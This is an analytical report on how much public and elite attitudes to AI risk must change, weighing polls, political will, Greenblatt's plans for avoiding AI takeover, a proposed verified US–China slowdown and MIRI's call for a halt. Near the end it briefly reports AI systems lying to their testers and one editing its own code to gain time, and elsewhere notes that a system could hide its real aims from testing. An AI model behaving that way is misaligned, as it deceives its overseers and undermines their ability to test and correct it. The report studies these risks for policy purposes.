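# How much attitudes to AI risk must change, and whether gradual change is enough

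## What is being asked, and how attitudes are measured

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, especially by escaping human control. People who take this risk seriously disagree about what society must believe before it will respond well. Some expect concern to grow gradually as AI becomes more capable, and think this will lead to an adequate response. Others think the public and its leaders will keep doing too little until they see AI in a new way.

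In the United States in 2026, many people say they worry about AI, but few treat it as a top voting issue. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of registered voters in a poll from around the start of June thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their two top issues. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, describes leaders who handle AI the way they would handle a possible war. The American and Chinese governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down nearly all the existing ones and send inspectors into each other's data centres. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal. This report asks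 whether public worry that grows a little each year could lead to such a response, and whether so large a change is needed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, dismisses proposals to regulate a little more, or to react to problems as they arise, saying "This won't be enough."

Leading companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The worry is that people may not be able to control it. Engineers train such a system by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing its aims line by line, so it may end up with different aims from the ones they wanted. The difference may not show or matter while the system is weak, but a much stronger system could act on it, hide it, and resist correction. Astral Codex Ten gives some reasons to expect the problem to get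 worse as AI improves: stronger systems act more on their own, scheme more coherently, and have more options unlike anything in their training.

Many people who worry about AI are worried about job losses, deepfakes, biased decisions or AI-assisted hacking, which are different harms from AI takeover or human extinction. The post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, whose author runs a think tank that lobbies on AI risk, includes a search of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on governing AI. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them and "takeover" in one. The count depends on the words searched for, though, since about 7% of the submissions raised something like loss of control in other words. Fewer than 1% spoke of extinction or anything as final.

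### Five things "attitude" can mean

A voter might tell a pollster that AI worries her a great deal, put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten, and favour compulsory safety tests for new AI systems. She might also say that rent and her mother's hospital bills will decide her vote, and that she would rather drop the tests if they would delay a drug her mother needs by three years. Her answers are consistent. They combine high concern, a substantial probability estimate, low salience, support for a rule, and little willingness to accept its drawbacks, so a headline could truthfully present her as alarmed or as indifferent.

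Concern is how worried a person says they are about AI, and it is harder to measure than it sounds. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research, distinguishes what people think about a thing from how they feel about it, and notes that neither translates directly into what they do. In the 189 opinion surveys it drew on, 88% of the questions dealt with knowledge and beliefs, 4% with emotions and 7% with behaviour. The review also gives an example of how a result can be misread. In a British survey, 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits, which sounds fairly calm, but only 14% thought the reverse, so pessimists were twice as common as optimists. The largest group, 43%, thought the risks and benefits were equal.

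The probability people assign to a catastrophe is separate from their fear of it, since they can find an outcome frightening but unlikely. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey in which 1,100 people rated statements about AI in ten years' time by how much they expected each and how risky it seemed. Negative scores meant low ratings. AI that "decides about our death" scored −33% for expectation and 50% for risk, while AI that humans can no longer control scored 18% and 57%. Asking only about risk would have revealed little about what these people expected.

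Surveys that ask directly for a probability can be hard to compare. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%, and their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% when an adapted version of the question was put to the audience of an event at Harvard. The tenfold gap between the medians is not a reliable measure of how public and expert concern differ. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, the adapted question had an extra qualification, and the Harvard form offered ranges to tick, while the researchers could write in any number.

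Salience is how high an issue ranks among those a person thinks about, votes on or works on. Measures of it can depend more on how the question is asked than on anything else. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of American voters call it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan on AI regulation and jobs. Those voters were considering AI by itself, so they could call a plan important without ranking AI against other issues. The Argument got its 6% by letting people choose only two issues. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) let people name up to five in their own words, so it would count a person whose fourth worry is AI, whom a two-issue limit would leave out.

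Rankings can also sound more contradictory than they are. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* ranks AI above guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue. Just before the November 2026 midterms, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) ranked it well below living costs, and Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. An issue's salience can also change for unrelated reasons. Good Authority, a political science site, notes that a recession or a pandemic can push immigration out of voters' minds without changing how much they worry about it. The same article reports doubts among researchers about how well the importance people claim for an issue predicts their votes.

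Campaigners on all sides like to quote public support for a rule. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports a survey in which experts and American voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 large risks from AI, then chose whether development should pause, slow down, continue as it is or accelerate. This design measures views on probability, severity and policy separately, but ticking "pause" on a form commits respondents to nothing, and they may not have worked out what a policy involves. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of The Argument, made this second point about support for a universal basic income if AI causes mass unemployment, which she said depends a great deal on whether people imagine $15,000 a year or $50,000.

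For the harder plans, the most important attitude is willingness to make sacrifices, which a survey cannot reveal if respondents give up nothing by answering. Better evidence would be a choice with something to lose, such as a vote against one's own party or a company's decision to delay a profitable product.

### From private worry to political will

Political will is the readiness of those in power to accept drawbacks, such as delay or lost profit, to reduce a risk. *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) describes it more specifically as "committed support among key decision makers" for a particular solution to a particular problem. This requires enough decision makers to pass the policy, and they must share an understanding of the problem, be really committed, and think the solution could work. A claim that political will on AI is rising therefore means little unless it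 specifies the action, since a legislature might have ample will to fund AI safety research and none to halt the training of a new model.

Post and colleagues also point out that political will is a matter of both degree and passing a threshold. Support can build for years, but a bill either passes or fails. This gives some support to both sides of the dispute over gradual change, because concern may grow steadily for a long time with no visible result, and then a small further increase may be enough to pass a law.

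*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* roughly measures politicians' attitudes in four steps. A policymaker first knows that serious people see a big problem, then believes it, then pushes for safety, and finally pushes for it even when that requires some sacrifice. As of July 2026, its author counted 40 members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as humans, and roughly three who had reached the last step. These are one advocate's judgements, and a member can discuss a danger without believing in it, but the gap between 40 and three is unlikely to be due to rounding.

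Governments may fail to act for reasons other than a lack of will. *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a paper on the British government's website, recommends treating failures to act as collective action problems, in which each party might gain from acting together but has reason not to act alone. AI fits this description fairly well. The American and Chinese governments could each be willing to accept the losses from a slowdown and still not start one, because each expects the other to cheat. Greater concern about AI risk would not by itself remove that obstacle, although it might make both governments more willing to pay for inspections.

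### Gradual change and a changed picture

Incremental change means that concern, salience or support for rules grows while people's basic picture of AI stays the same. Reframing means that the picture itself changes, for example from seeing AI as a product to seeing it as a possible rival to human control. People who see AI as a product and grow more worried about it will want the usual protections against dangerous products, such as tests, warning labels and legal liability. If they come to see it as a possible rival, they have reason to ask who could switch it off and whether anyone should be building it at all.

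These two kinds of change can be hard to tell apart. Small changes add up, and a person who has revised a dozen opinions about AI may hold a new picture of it without being able to say when it formed. A quick change can also leave the old picture in place. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that after Anthropic's Mythos model drew attention to AI-assisted hacking, officials were more willing to discuss hacking but no more willing to discuss anything beyond it. A standard poll would not detect the difference, because people with either picture could answer "very concerned".

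Even the word "reframing" causes confusion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) uses it in its subtitle, but proposes winning public attention by talking more about the everyday harms of AI and less about extinction. Many people could respond to that message and still see AI as a product. Whether they would then turn to the larger danger is an open question.

Attitudes to AI risk include a view about where the burden of proof lies. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes a common assumption that things go well by default and that nothing need change until there is overwhelming evidence otherwise. People can keep that assumption even as they raise their estimate of catastrophe from 2% to 10%. It is also possible to decide that a 10% risk is intolerable while still estimating it at 10%. That change may matter more for policy than a higher estimate, but it would not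 show up in answers to questions about probabilities.

### The public and elites

Elites are the politicians, officials, leading scientists, company leaders and senior staff whose views directly shape AI policy or development. Their opinions can change even when the public's do not. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. By early 2025 it had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where the American vice president, JD Vance, said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* suggests changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition as possible causes. All of these could happen without voters becoming less worried about AI. Lawfare finds a similar shift among the G7 governments, from growing concern about safety back to talk of prosperity.

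Public attitudes can also change without elite attitudes changing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that elites and institutions shape policy more than popular opinion does on issues of low salience. If people worry about AI but vote on other issues, the decision is left to those who already have access to policymakers. In Brussels, that is mostly industry. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that of 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission figures in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

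Whose attitudes have to change depends on the safety measure, as Guest, of the research group Rethink Priorities, makes explicit in *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*. He uses the term for a point after which concern among "the relevant audiences" is high enough to make extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. A safety agreement between AI companies might require convincing only their leaders, while national regulation requires convincing people in government and perhaps voters as well. These groups also affect each other, since a senator who fears AI takes less of a risk in acting on that fear if voters share it.

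### Three questions for the evidence

How much political will is needed depends on the plan. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders its plans by the will they require, from strong international cooperation that allows ten years of safety work down to a small team inside a company that gives it little support. The first of the two imagined countries may already have close to enough will if the less demanding plans would be enough, but it has a very long way to go if only the most demanding one would.

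Evidence about how attitudes change comes from repeated polls, persuasion experiments, the aftermath of AI incidents and the history of other dangers. Most of it calls for caution because people who answer a poll today are judging the systems they know, as the title of *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* suggests (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI as broadly capable as a person). According to the post, dramatic evidence of stronger AI could shift opinion very quickly, as happened with COVID. Low concern now, or a gentle upward trend, is therefore weaker evidence about later concern than it looks.

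Guest sees a reason to doubt that attitudes will change before the danger arrives. The events most likely to convince people are a serious but survivable disaster or a display of very powerful AI, and systems capable of either might not be far from causing a catastrophe. If AI improves fast enough, the public may have no time to change its mind. Many of the measures that specialists favour also look slow to implement, so people have to become concerned early enough for those measures to be put in place.

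## How much political will each plan for avoiding catastrophe needs

Plans for avoiding an AI catastrophe differ in whom their supporters have to convince. The least demanding plans require about ten committed employees at each leading AI company, and managers who let them do the work. The most demanding require the US and Chinese governments to jointly stop the most advanced AI work, possibly for decades. In October 2025 Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, grouped the possibilities into five plans, with rough estimates of the chance of AI takeover under each. If each more demanding plan lowers that chance, modest growth in concern is useful at any level, but if the chance stays high under all but the most demanding plan, most of that growth does not reduce the risk.

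### From ten employees to two governments

Plan E describes a world in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt puts the chance of AI takeover in that world at 75%, and thinks the main priority would be raising political will, since safety researchers would have little else to work with.

Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works on safety with little support from management and a limited share of the company's computing power. The team needs little more than its managers' tolerance. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes this as roughly today's world and gives Greenblatt's estimate of the risk as about 45%.

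Plan C depends on the leaders of whichever company is ahead using their lead time for safety. Lead time is the months or years a developer or government has before a competitor catches up, and Greenblatt puts it at two to nine months for a leading company. Plan B needs the US government to secure a lead of one to three years. Plan A needs strong international cooperation, which would allow about ten years for safety work. Greenblatt puts the remaining risk under Plan A at 7%.

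These figures are one person's judgements, as there are no past cases from which to estimate failure rates. By July 2026, Greenblatt had raised his estimate of the risk under Plan A from 7% to about 19%, with 7% requiring a near-ideal version of the plan, and left Plan D at about 45%. That cuts the benefit of getting from D to A from 38 percentage points to 26. If his 75% for Plan E still stands, getting from E to D reduces the risk by 30 points. On these numbers, having ten people at each company who take the problem seriously reduces the risk slightly more than going from there to an arms control treaty. Greenblatt concluded that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders make the important decisions.

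Companies could improve a lot without a treaty. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites ratings by SaferAI in which the best company scores 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use at any company would score 59%. This suggests that each company is failing to do things that a competitor already does, though the ratings are not probabilities of survival.

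The post criticizes Greenblatt's framework for treating political will as fixed when people can change it. That criticism is fair coming from a campaigner, but an engineer deciding what to do next month with a small budget has more reason to take other people's will as given.

### A deal between the United States and China

The July 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Greenblatt co-wrote with five others, is the most detailed account of how political will might reach the top of his scale. In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 election, and in 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown. China accepts, both countries pause all new training runs, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030 (summarised in Hamamoto, *What Is AI 2040?*, 2026). Few American voters ranked AI among their top issues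 in mid-2026, so in this scenario AI jumps from a marginal political issue to the dominant one in a little over two years.

The American government in the scenario is deliberately made unusually wise, but China is meant to behave as it really would. Astral Codex Ten explains the scenario's case for why China might agree to an enforced tie. Chinese leaders have similar worries about social disruption and losing control, and they are behind, so a tie would be better for them than continuing the race.

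Each government could inspect the other's data centres, so neither would have to trust the other. Inspection also means that governments don't need to fear AI as much to make a deal. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, one commenter imagined a superintelligence efficient enough for either government to run in secret. A deal would then hold only if each government feared the technology enough to leave its own copy switched off, knowing that the other might be cheating. The commenter called this a significantly higher bar than the one for a deal that inspectors can check. A president who thinks AI takeover is fairly unlikely could still sign a deal with inspections if he thinks losing a race to China is bad enough.

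The political will also has to last. A deal running from 2029 to 2040 must survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Astral Codex Ten points to the record of arms control. Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted only a few years. The paper proposing the deal also gives technical reasons to finish within a decade or two. It estimates that about 1.5% of existing chips would escape detection, and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would improve until small, easily hidden machines could train dangerous systems. The deal therefore needs strong support for a decade or two, and then a decision to trust AI with much of the world.

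In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi collected reactions to the scenario. The loudest objection was that superintelligence is not coming soon, so nobody should make large sacrifices to prepare for it. Thezvi thinks this is wrong, but agrees that anyone who believes it should oppose the plan. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote of an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies nearly unlimited power and people, like him, who do not. If Lee is right, making the second group a little more worried about AI will not get them to support Plan A.

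Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, said he did not know which of these worlds he was living in. He suggested that the two camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and commit to considering a slowdown if enough of them appear. This would be a clever way to get a conditional promise from people with little concern today, since sceptics could sign expecting the signs never to come. thezvi asked who would make such an agreement and who would honour it, given how many supposed red lines people have already crossed. Writing the warning signs into law would make them harder to ignore, but passing that law would take much of the political will that Buterin hoped to do without.

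A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement argued that the scenario assumes American leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view by 2028: that there is a race to superintelligence, and that any decision about AI is therefore also a decision about China. Most politicians, in the reader's view, see AI and China as separate subjects, so the scenario requires a fairly specific change in how they think. The reader also asked why a government that had come to see AI as so dangerous would leave it in private hands rather than take over the companies. A change in how leaders see AI could lead to nationalisation or a faster race as easily as to a treaty.

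Several critics doubted that the two governments could find terms they would both accept. Yishan thought China might agree to be America's equal in AI but never to a deal that fixed it in second place, and Prakash added that America would insist on staying ahead. thezvi admitted that if they were right there might be no deal to make, but he noted that many agreements looked impossible until shortly before the parties signed them.

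Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, objected that the plan's controls on computing and research violate at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and privacy, and called it a recipe for authoritarianism. But he said that evidence of fast progress and a real risk of losing control would change his mind. So his objection depends partly on how likely he thinks the danger is, though someone who accepted the danger could still reasonably fear the powers governments would gain.

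Maxwell Tabarrok, another critic, asked what anyone could have learned about making Anthropic's Mythos model safe if the world had paused AI in 2023. This is a good question, because a pause that starts too early may leave researchers with nothing useful to study. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, replied that the plan is to move quickly to AI as capable as the best human experts and only then pause. In the scenario, that pause begins in 2035, so under this plan the timing of political will matters a lot, as well as the amount.

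Greenblatt thinks Plan A is unlikely to happen, but says it is fairly robust to partial or clumsy implementation, since inspections and openness about research would achieve a lot on their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, his co-author, has moved towards a more gradual route. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that he regretted that the plan had almost nothing important happen before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first, because it might be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he also thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American progress would slow China's too. His early measures include protection for whistleblowers, tracking of chips, and limits on how much of a company's computing power can go to research, for example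 20%. Legislators could pass all of these while still thinking of AI as a product.

### A halt, or some luck

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think much more is necessary. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) they describe four ways the world could respond to advanced AI and find only one acceptable. That one begins with an "Off Switch", the legal, technical and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere on demand. It leads to a "Halt", a worldwide ban on developing and deploying the most advanced systems until scientists have good reason to believe they can proceed without catastrophe. They say the necessary research could take decades.

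They reject three responses: a US government project that races to dominate AI, light regulation of private companies much as now, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's progress. They rate the danger of losing control as high under the first two and medium under the standoff, which they reject largely because they think it carries a high risk of war. So even they think the danger of losing control varies somewhat among plans that stop short of a halt. They favor a complete halt because, they argue, researchers have little understanding of how advanced systems work and no reliable way to control something far more capable than themselves. If that stays true, an extra six months won't be enough for a company to solve the problem.

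Preparing for a halt can be separated from deciding to halt, though. Barnett and Scher argue that building the Off Switch should be uncontroversial even among people who see no need to use it. Governments could want it to deal with terrorists or unstable rivals. A moderate increase in concern could therefore be enough for the preparations, and only the decision to halt would require a much bigger change of view. However, it is doubtful that governments would build the Off Switch without expecting to use it, because rivals would have to accept intrusive monitoring just to have the option.

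Nate Soares, also of MIRI, thinks *AI 2040: Plan A* would probably fail as written, because people using AI to help them work on alignment (getting an AI system's aims to match what people want) would likely settle on wrong answers. However, he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to halt. *AI 2040: Plan A* expresses sympathy for a halt, which it calls Plan S, but also concern that it would be unstable and hard to get agreement on.

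The public may find a halt easier to support than a managed slowdown, and Kokotajlo expects large parts of the public to demand a halt. In the discussion of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?*, one commenter argued that recent political momentum pointed much more towards Plan S than towards Plan A, and asked why campaigners did not use it. Another replied that a ban could not last forever, and that the world would face the same choice again when it collapsed. It is harder to place the plans on a single scale of political will if a halt is easier to campaign for than mutual auditing of data centres but much harder for governments to carry out.

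Holden Karnofsky, a longtime funder of AI safety work, is much more hopeful about modest efforts. He titled his essay *Success without dignity* in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who had written that humanity was likely to fail but could at least do so with more dignity by trying harder. Karnofsky argues that we have a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the research fields and communities working on the problem hardly grow in size or influence. In his earlier success stories, a leading AI company and an organisation that sets and monitors standards make many good choices, whereas this one does not require people to be so wise.

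He hopes the first systems with roughly human abilities will be fairly easy to align. If their trainers rarely reward them by mistake for deceiving or overpowering the people in charge, they may learn simply to do what those people intend. Small improvements in training could then make the difference between success and failure.

This could well be true, but a nontrivial chance of success can still be low. Greenblatt's Plan E, the worst of his five, leaves a 25% chance of avoiding takeover, which most people would also call nontrivial. Karnofsky's argument gives good reason to keep making modest efforts, since some of them might be decisive, but much less reason to be satisfied with them.

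### What ten points of probability are worth

Greenblatt and Karnofsky both describe worlds in which a little more effort lowers the risk a little, while on the MIRI view most of the benefit comes from the last increases in effort. The overall risk is the sum, over every level of political will, of the chance that the world ends up at that level multiplied by the risk at that level. Moving some probability from one level to a safer one therefore lowers the overall risk by the probability moved times the difference between the two risks.

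Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, estimated the chance of avoiding takeover under each of its plans, which resemble Greenblatt's but are not identical. Hamamoto reports these estimates, along with the range of odds that five of the paper's authors gave for each plan happening. Lifland says he is not at all confident in the precise numbers. The table converts his estimates into risks of takeover and adds illustrative odds of each plan happening. These odds fall within the five authors' ranges and add up to 100%, leaving out a halt and other outcomes for simplicity.

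| Plan | Risk of takeover | Authors' odds of the plan | Illustrative odds | Contribution to expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified US–China slowdown | 28% | 3–15% | 10% | 2.8 points |
| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 50% | 8–15% | 10% | 5.0 points |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 55% | 8–25% | 15% | 8.25 points |
| C: leading company uses up some of its lead | 60% | 10–20% | 20% | 12.0 points |
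| D: race at nearly full speed | 75% | 25–50% | 45% | 33.75 points |
| Total | | | 100% | 61.8% |

Suppose that growing concern moves ten points of probability from Plan D to Plan C, perhaps because staff persuade the leading company's executives to be more careful. The risk is 15 points lower under Plan C, so the expected risk falls by a tenth of that, or 1.5 points, from 61.8% to 60.3%. The risk is still high, but this small improvement in humanity's chance of keeping control of its future requires no treaty.

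Some steps are worth more than others. Moving ten points from C to C+, or from C+ to B, gains half a point, while moving them from B to A gains 2.2. Moving them from D to A gains 4.7, about three times as much as moving them from D to C. On Lifland's numbers, a campaigner should therefore prefer the step from D to C if it is more than about three times as easy to achieve as the step from D to A. It probably is, because it can start with one company's leaders, while the step to A needs two rival governments.

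Lifland's estimates also suggest that delay is only part of the benefit. He expects the period between AI that can fully automate coding and AI capable of taking over to last about 1 year in a race and 1.1 years under Plan C. Five extra weeks can hardly account for the 15-point drop in risk, so most of the drop must come from how the company uses the time and how much of its effort goes into safety.

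Suppose instead that the risk is 95% under all five plans, and falls to 10% only with a halt. These numbers are invented and are not MIRI's, though some people hold views like this. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario put the chance of extinction or losing any real control at 98% if leading companies' research continued in anything like its present form.

In this world the expected risk starts at 95%. It stays there if ten points of probability move from D to C, or even from D to A. If each step short of a halt lowered the risk by one point, moving ten points from D to C would reduce the expected risk by 0.1 points, while moving them from D to a halt would reduce it by 8.5. Years of successful campaigning for better company policies could therefore make no noticeable difference to humanity's prospects, unless they also made a halt more likely.

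If Soares is right that a US–China deal could lead to a halt, and one deal in five did so, the risk under Plan A would be 78% instead of 95%, because the risk after a halt is 10%. Moving ten points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would then reduce the overall risk by 1.7 points, slightly more than the move from D to C did in the gentler world. So people who think only a halt will work can have good reason to support smaller measures if they expect them to lead to one. They have much less reason to support measures that reassure everyone and end the discussion.

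Many people will be unsure which of the two worlds they live in. For someone who thinks the two are equally likely, moving ten points from D to C is worth about 0.75 points, half its value in the gentler world.

### How hard alignment is, and how fast AI improves

Whether the risk falls gradually or stays high until a halt depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be. If a careful company can solve it in six months, a Plan C lead might be enough, and only a small group of company leaders could need to change their minds. If it takes a decade, only something like Plan A would provide enough time. If it takes several decades, the MIRI halt begins to look necessary, and the change in attitudes would have to last as long.

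Kokotajlo is confident that a few months is too short. He told 80,000 Hours that testing may not reveal the worst failures in time, because a system could hide its real aims, and that researchers may have to stop and start again more than once on the way to superintelligence. He doubts that even a decade would be enough for humans working alone, but thinks a few years might be enough with a huge number of trustworthy AIs helping them with the research. Barnett and Scher would presumably ask how anyone could know that the AIs were trustworthy.

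Even people who favour the same plan disagree about how well it would work. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, Greenblatt puts the chance of takeover at about 19%, and Lifland's figure implies 28%. This is a substantial spread for people who worked on the same scenario, though they may not be estimating exactly the same thing. Outsiders have no good reason to treat any of these figures as more than an informed guess.

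The speed of AI progress determines how long attitudes have to change. If the most capable systems improve slowly, concern could grow a little every year and still reach the level that Plan A needs before anyone builds superintelligence. Kokotajlo's median estimate in July 2026 was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If that is right and companies keep racing, the United States and China have about two years from December 2026 to make a deal. Persuading the leaders of a few companies to slow down would be difficult in that time, but it would not have to wait for an election.

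## Arguments over whether society will respond in time, and how their predictions have fared

People were arguing about whether society would deal with AI risk in time long before much AI existed. Some made predictions between 2011 and 2023 that can now be compared with what happened. Governments and the public have given the danger much more attention than the more pessimistic forecasters expected. It is far less clear that this attention will produce rules strong enough to prevent a catastrophe, which those forecasters always cared about more.

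Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, wrote out the case for hope in 2013, using an outline by Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks. Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument, and Shulman did not necessarily accept the details. It makes three claims:

1. If visible signs come before AI as capable as people, powerful decision makers will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signs will probably come first.
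3. If decision makers take safety measures, the arrival of such AI will go fine.

Muehlhauser noted that the argument is not strictly valid. Also, if each of its three claims has an 80% chance of holding, given that the others do, the chance that all three hold is only about 51%. His own doubts were larger. He put the chance of no visible signs above 10%, thought elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their safety measures to be insufficient.

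### Whether anyone would see it coming

The argument for hope depends on AI progress being gradual and public. New ideas in AI usually need years of small adjustments, and performance in vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly when the argument was made. Tests comparing machines with people also affect what observers expect, and more machines should pass such tests as AI approaches human ability.

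In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky instead described a small team of programmers in a basement using new insights to build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He expected its abilities to leap ahead within weeks or hours. If he was right, Shulman's argument fails, because governments can't regulate a project they don't know about.

Even people who expected some warning disagreed about how much good it would do. Muehlhauser (2013) collected several of their predictions in *Elites and AI*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected it to become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that human-level AI was coming soon, and expected researchers and governments to grow more concerned as a result. He also thought each problem of controlling AI would resemble a slightly easier one that people had already faced with slightly less at stake. The cryptographer Wei Dai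 considered a future of steady progress in AI and apparent progress in safety. He thought mainstream elites might still scramble at the last minute to slow AI down, probably too late to matter.

Matthew Barnett, a forecaster of AI progress (not MIRI's Peter Barnett), argued in November 2023 that society was already waking up to AI risk. He criticised "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" in stories about AI catastrophe, where nobody outside a small community notices the danger until the end. He thought people often plan ahead, listen to experts, and naturally care about not being killed by AI. He also expected AI to improve noticeably over years, which would let researchers demonstrate failures in weak systems before anyone built strong ones.

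Matthew Barnett could cite several responses to AI risk from 2023. Many leading AI scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction, an open letter called for a pause, Congress held a hearing, Britain organised a summit and President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. AI had done relatively little harm by then. Barnett thought impressive new language models had prompted most of these responses, rather than any special push by campaigners. If so, attention should keep growing as AI improves, whether or not anyone campaigns.

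Years of visible AI progress might still give little warning of the last stage. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that going from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take about a year, or only a few months. Most of the signs during that time would appear inside the company doing the research, and outsiders would depend on the company to disclose them.

### Why people might see the danger and do nothing

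Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a psychological reason to expect inaction. He starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students answered a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough.

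Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm faces. A fire alarm solves this problem. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under the door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

He predicted that no event would do this for AI. He thought leading scientists would accept that AGI was near only once they could see how to build it with their current tools, or once their own work stopped feeling difficult, and that by then there would be almost no time left. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing now.

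If Yudkowsky is right, people may need permission to act more than they need evidence. One reader of the essay pointed out that people also obey fire alarms because they have done fire drills at school since childhood, and suggested choosing AI milestones and practising the response to them. Buterin's list of agreed warning signs is close to such a drill.

In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that warnings can also come too early. They named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. They think the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, when the technology is still too weak to justify it. Everyone else rightly dismisses it, and then struggles to take the same alarm seriously once the technology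 has improved. Their examples include AI systems that lied to the researchers testing them and one that tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task. People used to say that such behavior would count as a warning, but by the time it happened, in small and unimpressive ways, researchers had become used to it.

*The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* adds that several warnings have already failed because even the experts disagreed about what was happening. Its author reacted strongly to ChatGPT, but had already spent years working out what each new ability would imply. This may be the best argument for slow persuasion, since years of it can seem to achieve nothing and still determine how people react when something dramatic happens.

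### Whether a disaster would change much

*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) treats COVID as a practice run for AI. In early 2021, Soares had urged people who worry about catastrophes to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, and by 2022 he thought they had achieved approximately nothing. His test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. A pandemic had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and by his account only a handful of researchers wanted the work to continue. He reasoned that if campaigners could not get it banned even then, they would not get governments to restrain AI, where opponents have far more money and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

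His readers gave counterexamples. Governments took strong action after the September 11 attacks, and they dealt with the Y2K computer bug and began tracking asteroids without waiting for a disaster. A reader in Britain concluded from the pandemic that policy was easy to influence. Another said that activists normally allow six to ten years to get significant legislation passed, and expect many failures first. These points are a good defence of governments, but six to ten years is too long if, as Kokotajlo thinks, there may be only about two years left.

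A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a government would have to do better than any government ever has. People who think alignment is easier can settle for much less from politicians. There has also been a little progress on Soares's test case. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, though this fell far short of a worldwide ban.

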